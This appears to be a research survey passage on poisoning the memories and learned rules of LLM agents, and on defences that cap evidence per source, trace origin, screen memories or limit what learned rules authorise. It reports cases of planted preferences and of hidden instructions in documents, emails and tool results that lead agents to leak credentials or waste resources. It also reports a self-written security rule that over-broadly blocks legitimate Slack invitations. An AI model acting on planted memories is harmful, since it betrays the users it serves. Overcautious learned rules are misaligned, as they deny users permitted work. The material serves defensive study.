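*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack called Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The attacker gave the agent problems with correct solutions that used methods suited only to unusual circumstances. Each problem came with a warning of severe consequences if the agent used another method. When the agent reflected on these cases, it wrote general rules and applied them to ordinary tasks where they failed.

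The table compares accuracy after ordinary learning with accuracy after the attack.

| Agent and model | School mathematics | Medical questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 91% → 40% | 87% → 43% | 98% → 87% |
| LangChain agent, GPT-4o | 93% → 39% | 86% → 45% | 99% → 88% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 99% → 29% | 93% → 69% | 100% → 96% |

In the tool tasks, the attack was meant mainly to waste resources, and it more than doubled the number of steps per task in all three agents. Wang and colleagues also compared five models, all now outdated.

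| Model | Accuracy lost in mathematics | Accuracy lost in medicine | Extra steps per tool task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27 points | 23 points | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46 points | 37 points | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51 points | 43 points | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 points | 46 points | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54 points | 41 points | 1.7 |

They suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable, because those models follow the warnings more faithfully. GPT-4o lost about twice as much as GPT-4o mini, but that is only one pair of models. The OpenClaw agent, which used a newer model and different software, lost much more than the others in mathematics but less in medicine.

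The true cases did little damage by themselves. In mathematics, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with the warnings and only 15% without them. Although the warnings were invented, 40% of attacks got past a model that checked inputs and memories for errors and harmful content.

The attack was also weak when most cases in the batch the agent reflected on were ordinary, and strongest when every case came from the attacker. That condition is hard for an attacker to meet when the agent has a varied workload. *Membrane* (2026) describes a security memory that learned from both genuine and poisoned examples. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, and mistaken refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

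Pan and colleagues tested genuine experiences without such warnings. In one condition, the records were authentic but came from a narrower range of circumstances than the questions that followed. Depending on the model, between 47% and 71% of answers to the multiple-choice questions changed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 47% of its answers, more than twice its rate with fabricated records, though this comparison is rough because the questions counted for each model differed between conditions. Checking that every record was true would not have prevented these changes.

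Another condition changed only which genuine experiences the agent kept. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 29% of the affected questions correctly when it learned from the skewed selection and 96% when it learned from the full set. The full set also contained more evidence, so the improvement isn't due to balance alone.

One genuine incident can produce an over-general rule. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a defence that writes a security rule after each attack it observes. A hidden instruction led an agent to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED correctly identified the harm but often wrote a rule broad enough to block ordinary invitations. The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks before the incident and 18 (36%) afterwards. In a second batch of runs, the completion rate fell less, to 52%. The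 agent still completed unrelated tasks, and SED still blocked the original attack.

Further incidents of the same kind didn't broaden the rule. The attack also works only if the agent follows the original instruction, and three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, did not.

SED uses a language model as a gate to decide whether an episode was harmful enough to learn from. In ten attempts, forged reports of harm never passed the gate, because it assessed what the agent had done rather than what the reports claimed. But the gate checks only whether something bad happened, so it let a real incident through without evidence of how broadly the resulting rule should apply. Noor and Jiang also tried checking how broad each new rule was before SED stored it.

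### Attacks that need only one write

Some attacks need no repetition because they imitate a stated user preference, for which one observation is normally enough. The attacker does this by making a document appear to state the user's own wishes.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call the delayed version of this attack sleeper memory poisoning. In their experiments, an assistant read a document containing hidden text and stored a false memory about the user. The researchers then started a new conversation without the document. They tested false preferences and beliefs separately from memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handles files.

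| Model | Stored false preference or belief | Stored false memory about actions | Followed preference or belief, if retrieved | Followed memory about actions, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 89% | 85% | 80% |

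The last two columns cover later tasks on a related topic. The software retrieved the false memory in 90% to 98% of these tasks, but in 3% to 18% of tasks on unrelated topics. Measured from document to later behaviour, the attack succeeded on related topics in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and beliefs, and in 3% to 66% for actions. On unrelated topics, it succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a new attack would succeed.

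Torres and colleagues' own attack sends a single email or calendar invitation to an office assistant. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistant stored the false content about 98% of the time, and the content affected a later task about 60% of the time. The high storage rate isn't surprising, since most of these designs keep a version of everything they receive.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one poisoned observation through longer periods of work. They added it to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks came from the same domain, such as banking or travel. The last column shows results for poisoned text that another model had refined against each memory system.

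| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

The share of poisoned observations that a memory system stores is a poor measure of the danger. Graphiti stored nearly all of them but usually returned related facts without the harmful part. Existing memories also weakened the attack. When agents had about 50 earlier conversations in memory and worked across several domains, the attack affected no later tasks with Letta and at most 5.3% with the other systems. But with Memora, 45% of sequences still included at least one affected task.

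Businesses are already trying this. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. The prompts were in links collected from email traffic over 60 days, and came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. They were usually behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source.

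All the companies were real businesses, and free software made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own Copilot.

### How much a repetition threshold would add

None of these studies tested a gate that requires a set number of observations, but the storage rates allow a rough estimate of how many exposures an attacker would need to pass one. Suppose the agent follows a claim only after storing it in three separate sessions, and each exposure succeeds independently at the rates Pulipaka and colleagues measured for memories about actions. The attacker would then need about 3.3 exposures on average with GPT-5.5 and 46 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The threshold therefore adds the least protection for the models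 that store poisoned claims most often. An agent running GPT-5.5 that checks the same poisoned page every week would probably meet the requirement within a month.

The agent may also create the repetitions itself. In *MemoryDojo*, an agent that acted on the poisoned text could record doing so, which created a new memory with the same content. Among later tasks that retrieved poisoned text, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one of these agent-written memories, depending on the memory system. With the refined text, the range was 37% to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories could make the instruction look like an established requirement. A system that counts entries without tracking their origin would count these memories as new evidence, although the attacker acted only once.

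An attacker would find it harder to pass StepLearn's gate with copies alone, because the gate counts successful predictions in later episodes. The attacker would have to make the predictions come true or choose ones that usually do. A false preference yields no prediction that software can check, so the gate does not protect against it.

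## What limits an attacker's influence on promotion

An agent can make forgery harder by limiting how much each evidence root can add to a rule's score. In the betting test, three forged failure reports can promote "always clear the cache first", and all three can come from one machine. If no machine can multiply the gambler's wealth by more than 4, however many reports it sends, the attacker needs three machines, because two can raise the wealth only to 16, short of the required 20.

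Such a cap makes sense even without an attacker. As Bara showed, repeated reports from one source add information only up to a ceiling.

### A cap on each evidence root

Suppose the coding agent collects five uncleared runs from each of several machines and treats each machine as one root. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the five runs as usual, then replaces any product above 4 with 4 and any below 1/4 with 1/4. Two or more failures reach the upper limit, and five passes reach the lower one. The lower limit keeps an attacker from blocking a true rule with many forged passes.

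The test's 5% limit on false promotion still holds. If the cache is harmless, a machine multiplies the wealth by 0.73 on average, compared with 1 for a fair bet, because the agent gives up more in large winnings than it saves on large losses.

But an attacker may need fewer corrupt machines if honest runs have already raised the wealth by chance. At a wealth of 5, one is enough, because it can multiply the wealth by 4 and reach the required 20. To allow for M corrupt machines, the agent can raise the requirement from 20 to 20 × 4ᴹ. Those machines can multiply the wealth by at most 4ᴹ, so the honest ones must still contribute a factor of at least 20. If the cache is harmless, the chance that they ever do so is at most 5%.

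The table shows how many runs this takes. The counts assume that the cache is to blame, that nobody interferes, and that the agent checks its wealth after each machine.

| Promotion rule | Wealth required | Machines an attacker needs, starting from a wealth of 1 | Average runs to promote the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 1 | 14 |
| Cap of 4 per machine | 20 | 3 | 26 |
| Cap, allowing for one corrupt machine | 80 | 4 | 35 |
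| Cap, allowing for two corrupt machines | 320 | 5 | 44 |

A corrupt machine can also delay the promotion of a true rule. If one machine reports only passes, promotion takes about 44 honest runs instead of the 35 in the third row.

The higher requirements are stricter than this example needs. If the requirement stayed at 20, one corrupt machine would raise the probability of false promotion, but it would remain below 2% because the cap discards much of the wealth that chance failures create. Two corrupt machines could raise it to about 14%, and three could promote the rule at any time.

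Promotion also depends on how a root is defined. An agent that works alone on one laptop would never promote anything if the laptop counted as a single root. The agent could instead cap only outside reports and count each of its own sessions as a separate root.

### When identities are cheap

A cap achieves little if the attacker can easily create new roots. Suppose the agent counts user accounts on a public forum instead of machines. For each extra corrupt account that the agent allows for, the attacker has to create only one more account, while the agent needs about nine more runs to promote a true rule.

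John Douceur, who named the Sybil attack in 2002, showed that this problem is hard to solve. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, a participant can tell them apart only by making each one prove it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the identities don't have to solve their puzzles simultaneously, one computer can solve them in turn and pass as any number. Asking known identities to vouch for new ones also fails once enough of the known ones are fake.

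An agent usually has access to an authority, such as a company directory, a bank or a build server that signs its results. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, counts two sources as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared data source, so two services from the same vendor count as one.

An agent that has to accept unknown accounts can look for signs of coordination among them. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) proposes a defence that examines metadata as well as content, because an attacker who controls several accounts tends to leave traces in the metadata. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose agents bid on the seller's own goods, which leads a buyer to mistake the bids for demand.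 The paper proposes a check that limits or rejects a belief change when the evidence for it is weak.

### Change detection with corrupt sensors

Statisticians have worked out how much a limited number of corrupt sources can delay an alarm. In Byzantine change detection, several sensors watch for the same change and report to a centre. An adversary controls some of them, knows when the change happens, and sees every honest observation. The centre knows that at most M sensors are corrupt, but not which ones.

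Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, study rules in which each sensor has its own CUSUM score. Under a voting rule, the centre raises an alarm when L scores are above a limit at the same time. L has to be greater than M, the number of corrupt sensors, or those sensors could raise a false alarm by themselves.

The adversary has a different best strategy for each kind of error. To cause a false alarm, the corrupt sensors all vote yes, so only L − M honest sensors have to be wrong. To delay a true alarm they all vote no, so L honest sensors have to agree. If γ is the required average time to a false alarm, and I is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change, the worst-case delay is roughly

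ln γ / ((L − M) × I).

The best choice of L is the number of honest sensors, H, if the change affects all of them. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, proved that no rule can improve on the resulting delay,

ln γ / ((H − M) × I),

when false alarms are very rare. Their proof has the corrupt sensors behave as mirror images of honest ones, reporting before the change as if it had happened and afterwards as if it hadn't. The centre can't tell M honest sensors from the M corrupt ones that contradict them, so only the remaining H − M are any use.

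By this formula, five honest machines testing the cache detect a change five times as fast as one. If one of the five is corrupt, they are only three times as fast, and if two are corrupt, they are no faster than a single honest machine. If three are corrupt, no rule gives a useful guarantee.

Adding up the highest scores fails because one corrupt sensor can trigger an alarm by reporting an enormous number. Fellouris and colleagues instead add up the lowest K − M scores, where K is the total number of sensors, which excludes extremely high scores from corrupt sensors. This matches the best possible delay when all the honest sensors are affected, and the centre doesn't need to know how many are affected. In simulations with one corrupt sensor and only two honest ones, an earlier rule from Bayraktar and Lai, which waits until any two sensors have each raised an alarm at some point, was faster.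 Adding the lowest scores did better when there were more honest sensors.

An agent that gathers evidence from the web violates nearly every assumption behind these results. It has no fixed list of sensors and no reliable upper bound on how many are corrupt, because anyone can add more. It rarely knows the failure rates before and after a change. The proofs require honest sensors to be independent, but the agent's honest sources may share a test server or a language model. The results also require the change to affect more than M honest sensors. If only two of a team's machines have a stale cache, a rule that allows for two corrupt machines can't reliably detect the problem.

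The results fit a company's own test machines much better, because their number is known and an attacker has to break into each one. The agent could then require agreement from at least M + 1 machines before it promotes a rule.

### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a kind of voting to filter the memories an agent retrieves for a task. A note such as "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" seems reasonable alone but is dangerous when the urgent email is a phishing attempt. For each memory, a model works out what it would lead the agent to do. The software discards any memory whose line of reasoning differs too much from the rest, and stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson to check future plans against.

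Wei and colleagues report cutting attack success by more than 95%. In tests on an agent that handles health records, success at the retrieval stage fell by that much, from 100% to about 2% or less. Success at changing the final outcome fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the search method. The reductions were smaller on general-knowledge questions, for example from 48% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary health-record tasks dropped from 83.0% to 71.3% in one configuration and rose slightly in another.

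The defence worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. In one setting, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with two memories and 4% with eight. But this depends on most of the memories being genuine, which Wei and colleagues assume. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries, because the forgeries become the consensus. Comparing memories therefore protects poorly against manufactured repetition unless the software first reduces the copies to their evidence roots.

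The method also doesn't work with a single memory. When Pan and colleagues adapted it for their MemForm benchmark, they had to skip the comparison whenever an agent had only one record. Torres and colleagues say that it doesn't suit memories that store facts, because these have no lines of reasoning to compare.

### Estimating what each memory causes

A more direct test is to change a memory and see whether the agent behaves differently. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One that looks routine contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there. Another looks suspicious but is harmless. Only neutralising the memory with the payment address prevents the leak.

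Replaying a task once for every memory is too slow for live use, so the software does it in advance to create training data. It returns to the moment before an action, has a language model remove any suspected harmful instruction from one memory, and runs the rest of the task with and without that edit. It then records whether the edit changed the action, prevented an attack, prevented a policy violation or made a failing task succeed. It repeats this several times and takes a majority vote to reduce the effect of chance. A smaller model learns to predict these four outcomes from the information available to the agent before it acts. In live use, the software neutralises any memory if one of its predicted risks is too high.

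Changing one memory at a time can miss the effect of a repeated claim. If three memories contain the same false payment address and the software edits one, the agent can still read the address in the other two. Each replay would then show no difference, although the three memories together cause the leak. To detect this, the software would have to edit all memories from the same root at once.

### Judging what to save

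Torres and colleagues designed a defence called AM-Sentry against their own attack on office assistants. A language model judges each memory before the assistant saves it, and AM-Sentry can screen memories again when the assistant retrieves them. Under the least strict of its three saving policies, the model checks only whether the information will be useful.

The middle policy scores a memory's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness. It rejects a memory if

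type × (1 − origin) ≥ 0.6,

where an instruction has type 1 and a fact has type 0, and the origin score runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. An instruction in an untrusted email (origin 0.2) scores 0.8, so the policy rejects it. A false fact scores zero wherever it comes from, so this part of the policy can never stop one. The memory also has to pass a test of usefulness and trust, but the policy still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned memories.

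The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist, and a second model looks for signs that the memory manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of poisoned memories with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval screen added, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time with the first three models and 20% with Llama, compared with an average of about 60% without a defence.

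The protection made the assistant only slightly less useful. On questions about a simulated working week, the similarity between its answers and the correct ones (an F1 score from 0 to 1) typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04. The exception was Llama, which also blocked many legitimate memories.

Torres and colleagues tested their defence only against attackers who didn't know about it, and they chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. Wording can greatly affect whether a model detects an attack. When they asked ChatGPT to look for hidden instructions, it caught 85% of attacks phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as polite requests or statements of fact.

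### Authority tied to origin

In Louck's defence, trusted software labels each memory with the channel it came through. The label determines what the memory may do, and the defence doesn't try to judge whether the memory looks malicious. Content from the user or an approved tool can lead to action, the agent's own notes can only inform action, and outside content can't authorise anything consequential.

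The label also carries over to anything made from the memory. Suppose a web page says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page, and weeks later the note looks like the agent's own idea. Louck's scheme still treats the note as untrusted, along with any output from a trusted tool that merely repeats the address.

The agent can use such a value when making a payment, changing settings or transferring data only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action. Changing the recipient or the amount cancels the approval. Planted web pages don't count as trusted sources, no matter how many there are.

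Louck compared this scheme with other kinds of defence on eight models. "Disguised" attacks hide where a value came from by using a summary, a trusted tool or several planted items that agree.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each memory derives from | 0% | 47% |
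| Controls that assume stored memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Authority tied to origin | 0% | 0% |

The third row represents systems like *MemLineage* (2026), which signs each memory and records its sources. Louck's version treats a memory as trusted when its sources are unclear, so a good paraphrase of untrusted content can pass as trusted.

The zeros in the last row follow almost directly from the design, because an attack counts as successful only if it does what the rule forbids. The defence still allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation, which is more informative. When Louck removed the option of confirmation by trusted sources in a separate test, the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Legitimate actions without two such sources need the user's approval, and Louck leaves open how often that would happen in practice.

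The guarantee depends on correct labels and on sources that really are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled one trusted source, no attacks succeeded. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring three confirmations reduced this to zero. When the two corrupt sources belonged to the same provider, simply counting sources again let 67% of attacks through, but checking for shared providers stopped them all.

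This defence does little for the cache rule. Clearing a cache is hardly consequential, so an untrusted web page could still persuade the agent to do it. Louck's scheme doesn't prevent biased answers either.

### True cases that lead to a false rule

Checks on origin and accuracy offer little protection when every case is real. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the agent learned from correct solutions that suited only unusual problems. If such cases arrive through an approved tool, Louck's scheme treats them as trusted. If they come from outside, the scheme can block a resulting payment or transfer, but the agent may still reason badly. AM-Sentry's checklist covers sources, contradictions and potential harm, and a correct solution can pass every check.

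A cap per root would help if the agent also applied it to the material it learns from. The attack was weak when most cases in a batch were ordinary, so the software could limit each root to, say, one case in ten. An attacker with many identities could get around this limit, and a real but unusual machine could still dominate if the agent rarely sees any other.

Comparing memories could expose an unsuitable method if the agent also retrieves enough ordinary cases. DriftGuard's replays could expose one even if the memory is true, because they test whether editing the memory makes a failed task succeed. Neither study tested this type of attack. The most direct defence is still a trial with falsification probes, as in FGSE. The attacker doesn't choose the probes, as long as the software doesn't draw them from the same poisoned history.

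### What a learned rule may authorise

Some false rules will get past every check, so the agent's software should also limit what a learned rule can do. Promotion can reasonably make the agent more confident in a rule without giving the agent new permissions. A rule could then affect how the agent formats a report or which test it runs first, but it couldn't add a payment recipient, share a file outside the company or switch off a confirmation step. The user would have to grant those permissions separately.

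Limits of this kind also reduce the evidence needed to promote a legitimate rule. The rule "stop asking before making payments" required a likelihood ratio of 40,000 because adopting it wrongly could do 10,000 times as much harm as failing to adopt it when the user wants it. Suppose the rule covers only payments of up to $50 to existing suppliers, and the ratio of harms falls to 10. The required likelihood ratio then falls to 40. If each approval is four times as likely from a user who wants the rule as from one who doesn't, three approvals are enough instead of eight.

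A spending limit caps the loss even when the attacker is certain to get a rule promoted. If all learned rules together can authorize at most $500 of spending before the user renews them, the attacker can steal no more than $500 through them before the renewal. The limit has to cover the rules jointly, because an attacker could otherwise plant twenty rules with a small allowance each.

Louck recommends requiring more confirmations for actions that could do more damage. Two are enough for routine actions that the agent can reverse. Large payments and permission changes need more, and the riskiest actions need the user's approval each time.

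Learned rules can do harm even if they can only add restrictions, never remove them. The security rule in Noor and Jiang's experiment only blocked actions, but it stopped many legitimate invitations. So restrictions need limits too, such as a narrow scope, an expiry date or a way for the user to override them. For a precaution like clearing the cache, the agent can keep suspending the rule at random, in test runs that an outsider can't forge.

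Strict limits also block some useful rules. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen removes any memory that contains instructions, unless it comes from a trusted source, because the screen treats memories as information, not commands. Most standing rules are instructions, so an agent that learned a good one from a public bug report would lose it. The software could instead keep such a rule as a suggestion for the user to approve.
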